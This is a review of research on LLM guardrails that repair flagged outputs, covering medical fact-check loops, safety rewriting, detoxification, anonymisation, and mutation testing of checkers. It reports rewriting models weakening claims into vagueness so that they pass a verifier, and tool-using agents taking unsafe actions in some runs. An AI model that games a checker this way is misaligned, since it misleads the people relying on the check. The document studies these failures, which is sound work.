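Before filtering, 65.3% of the answers were fully supported. Even if every surviving answer was fully supported, the filter erased a fully supported answer to at least 48% of the questions. It did less damage on two other sets of questions, where 36.5% and 51.2% of answers survived.

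The filter deleted so much because, with 30 annotated examples and a 95% target, its cut-off was the highest score that any unsupported claim received in those examples. One unsupported claim with a high score can therefore make the filter delete most of the claims it checks later. The exact figures are uncertain because Rehman and Yeh used only 60 questions from each set and GPT-6 Luna judged which of its own claims were supported. But Rehman and Yeh report how many answers survived as well as how many were supported, so readers can see how much the filter deleted.

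In an earlier comparison, Gao and colleagues tested their editing system, RARR, against the error-correction system of Thorne and Vlachos. The older system often cut a passage down to a single sentence. For one set of passages, it raised the share of sentences that human judges could trace to evidence from 35.4% to 48.3%, while RARR raised it to 43.4%. However, the judges found that the older system completely preserved the passage's intent in 16% of cases, compared with 90% for RARR. Gao and colleagues suggest that the older system shortened passages because it was trained on single sentences, so a better-trained editor might not do this.

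### Corrections that create new errors

The second 2026 study, *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, looked at a system that rewrites claims instead of deleting them. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) asked 160 questions about four guidelines from the European Society of Cardiology. Their design follows a medical fact-checking system that Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2025) described in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering through Atomic Fact Checking*.

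GPT-5.4 answered each question from memory. GPT-4.1-mini, an older and much cheaper model, split the answer into claims, compared each claim about the guidelines with five retrieved passages, and labelled it supported, refuted or unverifiable. If it refuted any claims, GPT-5.4 rewrote the answer using a list of those claims and the reasons they were refuted. This repeated until GPT-4.1-mini refuted no claims or GPT-5.4 had rewritten the answer three times. Masimov and colleagues ran the system three times with each of four search settings, which produced 1,920 final answers.

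The researchers audited by hand all 606 claims that the verifier refuted on its first pass. They classified 284 as true errors and another 235 as verifier mistakes, since these 235 agreed with the guidelines. Of the rest, 50 were correct according to a different medical source, and 37 followed a different version of a guideline. Between 44.7% and 50.6% of the refuted claims were true errors, depending on the search setting.

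The correction loops ended in acceptance in 85.2% to 95.1% of cases. To find out what acceptance meant, Masimov and colleagues grouped repeated flags of the same claim, which left 160 distinct claims, and traced what happened to each:

| Result of the audit | Claims | Ended correct | Weakened | Rewritten into an error | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True error | 59 | 38 | 8 | 4 | 9 |
| Verifier's mistake | 75 | 18 | 17 | 15 | 25 |
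| Correct by another source | 18 | 3 | 11 | 0 | 4 |
| Different guideline version | 8 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The last column combines claims that the rewriter left unchanged, claims that the verifier still refuted at the end, and claims whose outcome varied between runs or settings.

The system corrected 64% of the true errors. But of the 19 claims it rewrote into errors, 15 had originally been correct. In those cases, the verifier wrongly flagged a correct statement as contradicting the guideline, and the rewriter changed it as instructed. A better rewriter might not help, because following the feedback caused the error.

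The audit may overstate how many mistakes the verifier made. A practising internist confirmed the true errors, but the study describes no such confirmation for the claims labelled as verifier mistakes. GPT-5.4 independently checked those 235 claims and also refuted 113 of them. Either both models misread the guidelines in the same way, or some of the claims were wrong.

#### Claims weakened until they passed

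The system weakened 36 claims, and the audit had found true errors in only 8 of them. The loop's stopping rule makes this likely, because the verifier lets a claim through if the passages support it or if they do not contain enough to judge it. A rewriter can therefore satisfy the check by making a claim too vague to contradict.

For example, the guidelines define one kind of abnormal heart rhythm by an atrial rate of at least 170 beats per minute. Suppose an answer gives 175 and the verifier refutes it. The rewriter could change the number to 170 or write "a rapid atrial rate". No passage contradicts the vague version, but a doctor who needs the threshold cannot use it.

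Masimov and colleagues describe some of this weakening as safe but say it erodes content. In a clinical guideline, weakening can also make a claim wrong. Of the 59 true errors, 14 concerned the strength or direction of a recommendation, such as writing that a treatment "is recommended" when the guideline says it "should be considered". Weakening a correct "is recommended" to "should be considered" would make the opposite error.

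The instructions did not prevent weakening. The prompt, which also applied to the rewrites, told GPT-5.4 to be specific and not to hedge, because the researchers knew that hedged language could let errors pass the verifier.

#### What was left in the final answers

When the loops had finished, the verifier still refuted 76 claims. The audit found that 27 of these were right and 49 were genuine errors:

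- 26 were original errors that the system had not fixed.
- 17 were errors introduced by correction, or 35% of the total.
- 3 came from a different guideline version.
- 3 were other new errors.

The system still removed far more errors than it added. It resolved all but 26 of the 284 genuine errors it began with, a reduction of about 90%. Including all other genuine errors, the total fell from 284 to 49. Only 32 of the 1,920 final answers (1.7%) contained a genuine error that the verifier still flagged.

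The 1.7% does not include errors that the verifier accepted. To estimate these, the internist reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the models' verdicts and found 5 wrong. Masimov and colleagues had deliberately included claims that GPT-5.4 disputed, and after adjusting for this they estimated that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%). This would mean about 450 wrong claims among the 14,274 that the verifier accepted. If no two were in the same answer, nearly a quarter of the answers would contain one.

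The five errors were all small deviations, such as a threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of 170. None was an invented treatment or condition, though a small change to a threshold can still alter a clinical decision.

#### Why more rounds do not remove every error

Each round of repair can fix old errors and introduce new ones. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Correction Can Amplify Hallucinations*, give a formula for this in a system that repairs descriptions of images, audio and video. The system scores each claim for risk, based on how well the input supports it and whether anything contradicts it. Let *R*₀ be the total risk at the start and *R*ₜ the total after *t* rounds. Under their assumptions, the expected risk satisfies

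E[*R*ₜ] ≤ (1 − αε)ᵗ *R*₀ + (β + ξ) / (αε).

Here α is the share of claims repaired in each round, ε the progress made on each repaired claim, β the damage done to other claims, and ξ the information lost when the system extracts facts from the text. The first term shrinks with every round, but the second does not.

Suppose *R*₀ is 4, αε is 0.5 and β + ξ is 0.1. After three rounds the first term is 0.5 and the second is 0.2. After six rounds the first falls to about 0.06 while the second stays at 0.2, so most of the remaining bound reflects damage from the repair process. The bound is an upper limit, not a forecast, and covers only the risk that the system can measure. But it shows why errors introduced by corrections can account for a large share of the remaining risk even when a loop works well.

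A more promising remedy is to rewrite fewer claims. If the cardiology system had rewritten only claims that both GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4 refuted, it would have sent 383 claims to repair instead of 606. True errors would have made up 61% of those claims instead of 47%, and verifier mistakes would have fallen from 235 to 113, but 50 true errors would have gone unrepaired.

Of the distinct claims flagged under all four search settings, 56% were true errors, compared with 26% of those flagged under only one. A guardrail could rewrite the first group automatically and send the second to a person.

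### Whether the answer is still useful

Neither of the two 2026 studies measured whether the repaired answers helped anyone. The Leiden experiment compares strategies on the same answers, so it can show how judged support and the amount of surviving text change together, but not whether a reader would prefer the longer rewritten answer or the shorter one with fewer unsupported claims. Mulakkayala and colleagues did not measure completeness, helpfulness or fluency, and they do not recommend any of the three strategies over the others.

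In the cardiology study, people read the claims, so the researchers could recognise weakened claims and bad corrections. But they judged claims one at a time, and nobody rated whether a final answer would help a doctor decide what to do. The verifier also automatically labelled claims about the user's patient unverifiable and let them through, although these claims cover part of what a doctor would most want to know. The user described a patient in 100 of the 160 questions.

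Gao and colleagues came closer to measuring usefulness by testing whether a revised passage still answered the original question. They gave a language model the question and the revised passage, and asked it to extract a short answer. RARR's revisions raised accuracy by about 5% on factual questions. On yes-or-no questions that required reasoning, every editing system they tested lowered accuracy slightly, by up to 2.6%.

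A true correction can leave an answer wrong. One passage said that Homer Simpson has five fingers and therefore needs only one hand to count to five. RARR changed the number of fingers to four, which the evidence supports, but left the conclusion unchanged. The corrected claim would pass a check. Testing the final answer would catch the mistake, but this only works for questions with a known answer.

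Relevance also needs its own measure. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) describes training a model only to increase the share of its claims supported by evidence. That share rose by 24.7 percentage points, but the new answers won only 43.5% of comparisons with the original model's, apparently because some of the added facts had little to do with the question. When training also rewarded relevance, the share still rose by 23.1 points, and the answers won 54.4% of comparisons.

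*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in widely used measures of factuality, which give credit for any supported claim, even an irrelevant one. Leaving out irrelevant claims lowered the measured precision of models that gave long answers by 4 to 15 points. Both studies concern training, but a measure of this kind would also give full credit for the sentence about the menu.

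The survey *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends reporting how many claims a revision newly supports and how much of the original supported content survives. These measures would distinguish a corrected date from a deleted one and reveal damage to claims that were already right, but they would not show whether the remaining claims answer the question. To assess that, Mulakkayala and colleagues propose that several people rate the original and all three repaired versions for helpfulness, completeness and factual support, without knowing which version is which.

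## Repairs of unsafe, toxic or private text

Checkers use word lists, classifiers or a language model's verdict to decide whether an answer is safe, a comment is abusive or a case report reveals who the patient is. Unlike a checker of factual claims, they can't settle the question by comparing the text with a source.

### RAIL Guard's comparison of repair and retrying

Verma and colleagues gave four language models 1,200 prompts about health, finance, law, education, customer support and code. RAIL Guard scored 4,276 of the outputs from 0 to 10 on eight dimensions: fairness, safety, reliability, transparency, privacy, accountability, inclusivity and user impact. It gave 426 outputs an overall score below the threshold of 7.0.

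The researchers tried to fix all 426 in three ways, with up to three attempts each:

- The original model started again from the prompt without learning what was wrong.
- A separate model tuned for safety rewrote the output, using the evaluator's comments on each dimension.
- The original model revised its own output, using the same kind of comments.

GPT-5.2 then rated the results from 1 to 5 for utility, an average of helpfulness, specificity, actionability, completeness and tone. The flagged outputs scored 4.70 before repair.

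| Method | Pass rate, all eight dimensions | Pass rate, five "fixable" dimensions | Mean final score | Mean utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retry without feedback | 49.1% | 79.8% | 6.72 | 4.74 |
| Rewrite by the safety model | 96.9% | 96.9% | 7.24 | 3.65 |
| Self-repair with feedback | 60.3% | 86.6% | 6.71 | 4.78 |

The safety model brought nearly every output over the threshold but cut utility by 22.3%. Its rewrites were also less similar in meaning to the originals than the self-repairs were. Self-repair preserved utility but left four in ten outputs below the threshold.

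The methods look further apart in pass rate than in average score. The safety model's rewrites averaged only about half a point more than the self-repairs, but their pass rate was 37 percentage points higher. These rewrites still scored slightly below the average of all 4,276 original outputs (7.45). Because so many scores are near 7.0, small differences decide which outputs pass. RAIL Guard's fast and thorough scoring modes also correlated only moderately (r = 0.46), so some outputs would probably pass in one mode and fail in the other.

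#### Few of the outputs were dangerous

Of the 4,276 outputs, 0.9% failed on safety and 3.7% on privacy, while 93.0% failed on transparency, 92.8% on accountability and 82.5% on inclusivity. The last three dimensions cover such things as citing sources, acknowledging that an AI wrote the text and including diverse perspectives. Verma and colleagues call them structural because they think fixing them requires changing the system rather than individual outputs.

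Of the 426 flagged outputs, 175 were code. Working code that cites no sources could lose points on several dimensions without endangering anyone. GPT-5.2's rating of 4.70 before repair also suggests that many flagged outputs were already good answers. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how well these methods repair dangerous text.

#### The regression rate

Verma and colleagues report that repair made quality worse in 12.4% of the 169 outputs that self-repair failed to bring over the threshold. Of these 169, 21 got worse, 112 failed on the structural dimensions, and 36 failed for other reasons. The 21 that got worse are 4.9% of all 426 outputs.

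Even 4.9% may understate the damage, because it covers only outputs that failed. An output that passed must have improved overall, but it can still have become worse on one dimension. Accountability scores fell on average during repair. Nobody counted the correct statements or useful details lost in the accepted rewrites.

#### The evaluator scored its own advice

The evaluator that guided the rewriting also scored the result. This favours the two methods that received its comments over retrying, which received none. The safety model had a further advantage because it was instructed to satisfy all eight dimensions.

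User impact, one of the eight dimensions, covers helpfulness. RAIL Guard's scores for it improved under all three methods, but GPT-5.2 rated the safety model's rewrites as much less useful than the originals. Either at least one of the two judges was wrong, or their ratings measured different kinds of helpfulness.

No person rated the repairs, and Verma and colleagues call for a human study. GPT-5.2 was also one of the four models that wrote the outputs, so it sometimes judged its own work. All three authors belong to Responsible AI Labs, which publishes the RAIL Guard software. The loss of utility is more credible than the pass rates because it is unfavorable to the product and was measured by a judge that did not guide the rewriting.

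#### Does repair beat blocking?

The case for repair is partly practical. If a guardrail discards a flagged answer, the user waits while the model starts again, and the company pays for the extra attempts. Returning only a verdict of "unsafe" also discards the evaluator's findings about what was wrong. In the experiment, retrying took a median of three attempts, while the two repair methods took two.

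Self-repair supports this argument best, since it got more outputs to pass than retrying did, with no apparent loss of utility. The test behind the claim of no significant loss (p = 0.177) compared self-repair with retrying, not with the flagged drafts, but the mean rating did not fall below that of the drafts either. However, self-repair beat retrying by only 7 points on the five dimensions that Verma and colleagues consider fixable. They do not report how many of the 426 outputs met this narrower standard before repair.

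They recommend the safety model for high-stakes uses because it had the highest pass rate. That advice is doubtful for a field such as medicine, where leaving out a dose or a warning sign can also do harm. Only 27 of the repaired outputs concerned healthcare.

A second experiment tested agents that could use tools, such as software for transferring money or changing files. Three annotators had agreed on which actions were safe, so the results depend less on RAIL Guard's own judgment. Without a guardrail, agents took unsafe actions in 10.6% of 1,600 runs. Checking each action before it ran reduced this to 7.7%, and letting agents revise their plans after a warning reduced it to 7.1%. The difference between the last two rates was not statistically significant. Most of the benefit for tool use therefore came from checking and blocking. The agents completed about as many tasks as they did without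 a guardrail.

In 31 attempts to revise a plan, no agent switched to a different unsafe action. Verma and colleagues contrast this with the 12.4% regression rate and suggest that revising plans is safer than rewriting text. The 4.9% rate is a fairer comparison, and if plan revisions went wrong that often, there would still be about a one-in-five chance of seeing no failures in 31 attempts.

Pass rates also depend on which texts the researchers choose. Lek and colleagues reported an average of 60.7% for rewritten prompts, which combines 99.0% on one dataset, 55.0% on another and 17.0% on a third. A company using the same software could see any of these rates, depending on what its users write.

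### Toxic text

*Detoxification* is researchers' term for rewriting abusive language as civil language. A good rewrite removes the abuse but keeps any legitimate point the writer was making. For example, if a tenant insults her landlord while complaining about the heating, the rewrite should keep the complaint.

#### Passing a word list

The crudest method masks every word on a list of offensive terms. *AMEND* (Wang, 2026) compared it with systems that use a language model to rewrite sentences. On 100 toxic English sentences, the word-list check ranked masking first, with a pass rate of 100% against 87.7% for the best system.

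Wang also calculated an overall score by multiplying three numbers for each sentence: the word-list result, the overlap with a person's rewrite, and a measure of fluency. Masking scored 0.28, against 0.66 for the best system, but their overlap scores were almost the same, at 0.74 and 0.76. Nearly all of the difference came from fluency, which the program estimated partly from visible traces of deletion. A method that deleted the same words without leaving a placeholder might have scored much better while conveying no more of the writer's point. Wang used no human ratings that could test this.

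Adding up separate scores creates another weakness. Let *T* be toxicity, *S* similarity in meaning and *F* fluency, each between 0 and 1. With the weights that Wang uses to rank candidates, the score is

0.55(1 − *T*) + 0.30*S* + 0.15*F*.

If a rewriter turns the tenant's complaint into a pleasant remark about the weather, with *T* = 0, *S* = 0.2 and *F* = 1, the remark scores 0.76. This is higher than the 0.75 for a rewrite that keeps the complaint but remains rather harsh, with *T* = 0.4, *S* = 0.9 and *F* = 1.

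Wang prevents this by rejecting any candidate with similarity below 0.72 or fluency below 0.70 before ranking the rest. This would exclude the remark about the weather. The rule works only if the similarity ratings are accurate, and in this system the same small language model wrote and rated the candidates.

#### Local edits leave insults, free rewrites change the point

Park (2026), in *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?*, tested two ways of rewriting text with a language model. In one, the model received a list of the harmful words and had to change only those. In the other, it could rewrite the whole sentence. Thirty-one people compared the two results for each of 60 English inputs, without knowing which method had produced which.

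Local editing often left the attack in place. One input used an obscenity while calling somebody a "waste of space". The local edit removed the obscenity but kept the insult. The free rewrite, "You don't seem to be contributing much right now", won by 25 votes to 4.

Free rewriting sometimes changed the writer's point. One input called someone a liar and a fraud, and the free rewrite replaced the accusation with a suggestion that there might have been a misunderstanding and an offer to clear it up. The local edit still questioned the person's honesty, but in milder words, and raters preferred it by 23 votes to 8.

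One local edit changed "dumb" to "thoughtful" in "That was a dumb comment—think before you speak". This reversed the meaning, as deleting "not" did in the refund example, and the sentence now praises the comment it was meant to criticise. It could easily pass both a toxicity check and a similarity check, because it contains no offensive word and shares most of its wording with the original.

The free rewrite won for 39 inputs and the local edit for 15, with no clear winner for six. Most of the free rewrite's advantage came from inputs that Park had classed as mild, where it won 26 to 1. Among the strong ones, the local edit won 14 to 13. Park's division was rough and nobody else validated it, so it is not a sound basis for deciding when a guardrail should use each method.

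The result of automatic scoring depended on how the score was weighted. On 30 of the inputs, local edits won 86.7% of comparisons when the score counted only similarity and 23.3% when it counted only the reduction in toxicity. GPT-4o and a smaller version of it chose free rewrites more often overall, as the raters did, and matched the raters on about two thirds of the inputs where both gave a clear preference. But that is roughly the agreement expected by chance when both usually choose the free rewrite. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.07 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for the smaller model.

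The raters chose the better of two rewrites and did not say whether the winner was good enough. The study therefore shows how each method fails but not how often an accepted rewrite is wrong. It also used a single small model that is old by the standards of late 2026.

#### A similarity check that everything passed

*AraDetox* (El-Haj, 2026) reports failure rates. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote 10,500 abusive Arabic posts in standard Arabic and three regional varieties, and three native speakers rated 2,400 of the rewrites. Depending on the model and the variety, 86% to 93% of the rewrites kept the original meaning, and 12% to 25% added new content. The rewrites removed the offence in 87% to 93% of cases, though some of the remaining posts may never have been offensive.

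Every rewrite had a similarity score above 0.70, so a guardrail with that cut-off would have accepted all of them, including the roughly one in ten whose meaning the raters considered lost. *LLM in the Loop* (2025) describes a dataset of rewritten hate speech whose creators took a score above the same cut-off as a sign that two sentences meant the same. They used a different similarity model, so 0.70 may have been a stricter test there. They also asked the language model that wrote each rewrite whether the rewrite had kept the meaning.

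The Arabic failure rates are probably lower than an unsupervised guardrail's would be, because El-Haj had already regenerated refusals and rewrites that clearly changed the meaning, and a native speaker had reviewed the replacements. However, three quarters of the rewrites also had to change dialect, which may have led the models to add words.

#### Legitimate content that disappears

A rewriter can also remove mentions of people from a text. *Text Detoxification* (2025) includes a prompt that tells a model to preserve the original meaning when rewriting sentences and gives it examples to imitate. One example input is a complaint that the Catholic Church is more welcoming to an unrepentant rapist than to a married gay person. The example answer is "The church is full of unrighteous people". This omits the gay person and the criticism of how the church treats them, and it is arguably still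 an insult, aimed at everyone in the church.

Toxicity classifiers can encourage such deletions. Abusive comments often mention minorities, so a classifier trained on them may treat the mention itself as a sign of abuse. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) found this pattern in the data used in early attempts to make language models less toxic. As a result, the models got worse at handling text that mentioned minorities or used African-American English.

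In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) had people rate the outputs of detoxified models. After strong measures against toxicity, the raters judged most of the outputs that a classifier still considered very likely toxic to be harmless. In one model trained on heavily filtered text, 30.2% of the outputs that scored above 0.5 for toxicity contained the word "gay". The study changed how models generate text rather than rewriting finished text. But if a guardrail used a classifier with this bias, a rewriter could lower the score just by deleting the word.

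Newer checkers have related problems. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested nine systems on 300 posts that contained slurs, some used with hostility and others in the friendly or proud way that members of the targeted group sometimes use them. At least five people from the relevant community had judged each post. The systems agreed poorly with these judgments, with kappa between −0.10 and 0.30. WildGuard, the classifier that scored the rewritten requests in IntentionReasoner, flagged every friendly or proud use.

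WildGuard is designed for conversations with chatbots, so social media posts are outside its normal use. Chance and Chang told another checker, ShieldGemma, that such uses were allowed, but this helped only partly. Its average violation score fell by 0.13 for those uses, but also by 0.06 for the hostile ones. The task may be impossible from the text alone, since the community members judged each post assuming that its author belonged to the group.

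False alarms affect some users more than others. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) cites surveys in which Black and transgender users were more likely to lose posts or accounts for discussing identity or justice. Rewriting posts instead of removing them could make such losses harder to notice, because no post would be missing.

Standard tests miss much of this. According to *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025), a 2025 detoxification competition covered only explicitly offensive language with some neutral content beneath it. That excludes polite sentences with a hostile meaning, which local edits tend to produce. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (2025) recommends that detoxification tools suggest rewrites rather than enforce them. This would let a writer reject a rewrite that loses her point, but it does not help a chatbot's user, who sees only the final version.

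### Private text

Privacy checkers usually look for names, addresses, phone numbers and other *direct identifiers*. Removing these may not hide who someone is, because a combination of ordinary details can also identify a person. Privacy researchers call such details *indirect identifiers*.

Take an invented hospital note: "Maria Keller, a 52-year-old vet who moved here from abroad, has an infected dog bite." A guardrail replaces the name with "the patient", and the detector of direct identifiers accepts the result. But suppose that the hospital serves a city of a million people:

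| Detail | Share of people who fit | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 1 in 2 | 500,000 |
| Aged 52 | 1 in 80 | 6,250 |
| Vet | 1 in 1,250 | 5 |
| Moved from abroad | 1 in 5 | 1 |

This calculation assumes that the details are unrelated, which is rarely quite true, but it shows how quickly a few details can narrow down who the note could be about. The note probably fits only one person, even though it no longer contains a name or a phone number.

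A rewriter could make the details less specific. If the note says "a health professional in her fifties", and 1 in 8 people are in their fifties and 1 in 50 are health professionals, 250 people fit, so the patient is much safer. However, a doctor collecting cases of injuries among vets can no longer use the note. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on why the hospital wanted to share it.

#### Measuring the risk that remains

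*RAT-Bench* (2026) applies this reasoning in a test of anonymisation tools. The researchers generated artificial texts with direct and indirect identifiers and ran the tools on them. A language model then tried to infer personal attributes from what was left, and the researchers used US population statistics to turn its correct guesses into a risk of re-identification. Even the best tools were far from perfect, especially when direct identifiers had unusual formats or indirect identifiers were revealing in combination. Tools built on language models balanced privacy and usefulness better than the alternatives, but required more computing.

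Some methods protect privacy by adding random changes throughout a text. They follow *differential privacy*, a mathematical framework that limits how much an output can reveal about its input. In *DP-IPI*, Baroud, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026) point out that altering every word makes clinical text hard to use. They altered only the passages with indirect identifiers, which reduced the risk of re-identification and left the text more coherent. The benefit depends on finding those passages, because the method leaves any detail it misses unchanged.

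*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) describes a system that records what makes a transcript worth analysing before changing it. The system then produces several rewrites, limits how many specific details they may contain, and scores them on remaining privacy risk and lost usefulness. This addresses a common failure of earlier methods, which tended to produce either readable text that still revealed people's identities or private text with little value.

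If a guardrail replaces a person's name with the same false name throughout a document, readers can follow the story. But *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface* (2026) notes that consistent false names also preserve the links between mentions of the same person. Someone trying to identify that person can then combine details from different pages.

A test of this kind can show only that one method of identification failed at the time, not that the text is anonymous. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) argues that a privacy claim based on removing information from text is "always outdated". For example, a clinic might publish a staff page next month that makes the vet in the note easy to find, even if the note stays the same.

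RAIL Guard's privacy scores improved after repair, but Verma and colleagues did not test whether anyone could identify the people in the rewritten texts.

### Where the missing information is

In all three domains, the checker measures something visible in the text. The rest of the intent depends on information that lies elsewhere:

| Domain | What the checker measures | What it can miss | Where to find it |
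|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers | Scores on general criteria | Whether the answer still does what the user asked | The user's request |
| Toxic text | Offensive words or a toxicity score | Remaining hostility, or a legitimate point that has gone | The original text, the speaker and the audience |
| Private text | Names, numbers and other known identifiers | Whether the remaining details identify someone | Other records and what readers already know |

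Lost usefulness should be the easiest of these problems to detect, because the guardrail already has the user's request and the original answer. A judge given both can check whether the rewrite dropped a dose or left a question unanswered. The RAIL Guard rewrites that lowered the utility score by a fifth would be a natural first test for such a judge.

Comparing a rewrite of toxic text with the original can show whether the rewrite reversed a criticism or removed a mention of a minority group, but not whether the person using a slur belongs to the group it targets. A company may know this about some of its users, but collecting the information for every post would create a privacy problem.

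Privacy is the hardest case, because whether a text identifies someone may depend on a database that the company has never seen. Reading the text more carefully can reveal more indirect identifiers, but not which of them someone else could look up.

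## How to test the checker: coverage, planted faults and valid alternatives

A guardrail's accepted repairs are only as trustworthy as its checker. Software testers face the same problem when they ask whether any test in a suite would fail if the program were wrong. They call this quality the suite's *adequacy*. They cannot measure it directly, because nobody has a complete list of a program's bugs, so they use substitutes. The most common is how much of the program the tests run. A more demanding one is how many planted bugs the tests catch.

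### Running a line is not checking it

*Statement coverage* is the share of a program's statements that run during the tests. *Branch coverage*, also called decision coverage, is the share of the program's branches that run, so a test suite has to try each condition both when it holds and when it doesn't. Suppose the refund shop gives its members 10% off and calculates prices with three lines of code:

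```
def price(total, member):
    if member: total = total * 0.1    # should be 0.9
    return total
```

A test that calls `price(100, True)` runs every statement, so statement coverage is 100%. Adding `price(100, False)` brings branch coverage to 100%. But if the test requires only that each price is above zero, it passes even though members pay 10 instead of 90. Coverage shows that the faulty line ran, but as Wu and colleagues point out, the assertions determine whether anyone would notice a wrong result.

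A company can adapt line coverage from code to written replies by listing every term in its policy and marking those that some check addresses. The refund shop's policy has terms about the refund period, the receipt and unopened goods, but its rule addresses only the period. Such a list is a quick way to find unchecked terms, but it cannot show whether the check on the period works.

### How well coverage predicts fault detection

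Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, drew 31,000 random test suites from the tests of five large Java programs and measured each suite's coverage and how many planted faults it caught. For most of the programs, suites with higher coverage caught more faults. But those suites also contained more tests, and when the researchers compared only suites of equal size, the correlation always fell, typically to a low or moderate level. For the date library Joda Time, it fell from at least 0.80 to about zero. Stricter kinds of coverage predicted the number of faults caught little better than statement coverage did.

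They concluded that low coverage is a useful warning but high coverage is a poor target. In the same year, Gopinath and colleagues compared about 250 Java projects and found that statement coverage correlated strongly with the faults caught, while the number of tests played no important role.

Six years later, Gopinath and Holmes were among the researchers who tried to resolve the contradiction. Their paper, *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020), objects to comparing random suites of a fixed size, because developers don't write tests that way. Developers add tests to exercise something new, which raises coverage and size together, so holding size constant removes much of the effect that coverage has in practice.

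They therefore tried a more realistic comparison on 231 real bugs. They built suites by keeping a test only if it raised coverage, and compared these with random suites of the same size. The suites chosen for coverage were more likely to find the bug. Once coverage was complete, the best way to continue was to add tests that caught more planted faults. Coverage is therefore a good guide to what to test first, but it soon reaches its maximum and can't guide the choice of later tests.

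### Planting faults on purpose

*Mutation testing* starts with a program assumed to be correct. A tool makes many copies, called *mutants*, each with one small change, such as a different constant, a reversed condition or a missing statement. The tester runs the test suite on every mutant and counts how many fail at least one test.

A suite for the corrected price function, which uses 0.9, might have only one test, requiring `price(100, True)` to be 90. That test catches mutants that use 0.8, reverse the condition or omit the discount line. It misses a mutant that gives everybody the discount, but a second test, requiring `price(100, False)` to be 100, catches it.

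Some changes make no difference to what the program does. In an example from Inozemtseva and Holmes, a counter starts at 0, rises by 1 and stops when it equals 10. If a tool changes "equals 10" to "is at least 10", the counter still stops at 10. No test can catch such an *equivalent mutant*, so it should not count against the suite. If *M* is the number of mutants, *E* the number of equivalent ones and *K* the number caught, then

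mutation score = *K* / (*M* − *E*).

*E* is hard to determine, because no algorithm can always decide whether two programs behave alike. Inozemtseva and Holmes assumed that any mutant that a program's full test suite missed was equivalent. This made the study feasible, but it meant counting up to 35% of one program's mutants as equivalent, and some of those were probably real faults that the developers' tests missed. Meta uses a language model to detect equivalent mutants. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) reports that 79% of the mutants the detector labelled equivalent were in fact equivalent, but that it found only 47% of all the equivalent mutants. Simple preprocessing raised these figures to 95% and 96%.

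#### Do planted faults stand in for real ones?

*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) examined whether planted faults can stand in for real ones, using 357 real bugs in five Java programs. For 73% of the bugs, the developers' tests caught more planted faults when they included the test that exposed the bug. Among test suites generated by software, the mutation score, which is the share of planted faults a suite catches, predicted the detection of real bugs better than statement coverage did.

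For the other 95 bugs, the test that exposed the bug caught no additional mutant. Just and colleagues thought that better mutation tools could have imitated 32 of these, including one caused by searching for the first dot in a name instead of the last. They could think of no suitable kind of mutant for the remaining 63. A test suite with a perfect mutation score can therefore still miss a sizeable minority of real bugs.

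A 2018 study by Papadakis and colleagues found only a weak relation between detecting planted faults and detecting real ones among test suites of the same size. Chen and colleagues show why that result may mislead. In one case, 23 of the 6,068 available tests expose the bug, and about 91% of random suites containing a tenth of the tests include at least one of those 23. This leaves little variation for the mutation score (the share of planted faults a suite detects) to predict, so even a perfect relation would produce a correlation of at most 0.56. The evidence favours planted faults as a useful but incomplete substitute for real ones.

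### Planting faults in text

The method also applies to a text checker, with one addition. The tester collects replies that people have confirmed are good and makes three groups of altered copies. The first contains planted faults, such as a changed number, a lost negation or a missing warning. The second imitates typical bad repairs, such as deletion, vague wording and partial fixes. The third contains harmless rewordings, which correspond to equivalent mutants.

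Software testers discard equivalent mutants, which are code changes that don't affect behaviour, because no test of behaviour can catch them. Harmless rewordings are the counterpart in text, and they are worth keeping as test cases because a checker can easily raise false alarms on them.

Suppose the shop starts from this reply: "You can get a refund within 30 days. We do not give refunds without a receipt. You can exchange unopened items." The table compares the shop's original rule, which flags any refund period other than 30 days, with the stricter rule, which also requires the words "30 days" and "receipt".

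| Change to the good reply | Group | Original rule | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "30 days" becomes "90 days" | Planted fault | Flags | Flags |
| "do not give" becomes "give" | Planted fault | Accepts | Accepts |
| "unopened" disappears | Planted fault | Accepts | Accepts |
| Both refund sentences disappear | Bad repair | Accepts | Flags |
| "Refunds follow our policy" replaces them | Bad repair | Accepts | Flags |
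| "No receipt needed" replaces the receipt sentence | Bad repair | Accepts | Accepts |
| "30 days" becomes "thirty days" | Harmless rewording | Accepts | Flags |
| The exchange sentence moves to the front | Harmless rewording | Accepts | Accepts |

The original rule catches one of the six bad versions and accepts both good ones. The stricter rule catches three but rejects one of the good ones. The individual rows are more useful than these totals because they show that neither rule can detect a false statement about receipts.

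#### Choosing and confirming the faults

The planted faults should resemble those the guardrail's own rewriter produces. Foster and colleagues describe a system at Meta that plants relatively few faults, all related to one concern such as privacy and all of a kind that existing tests miss. A company could likewise begin with the failures that reviewers have found in its accepted repairs. For example, the rewriter might have made a threshold vague in medicine or left out a condition in customer service.

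Duplicate faults can distort the score. For example, fifty replies with a changed refund period mostly test the same ability. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) excludes both duplicate and equivalent mutants from its set of useful mutants.

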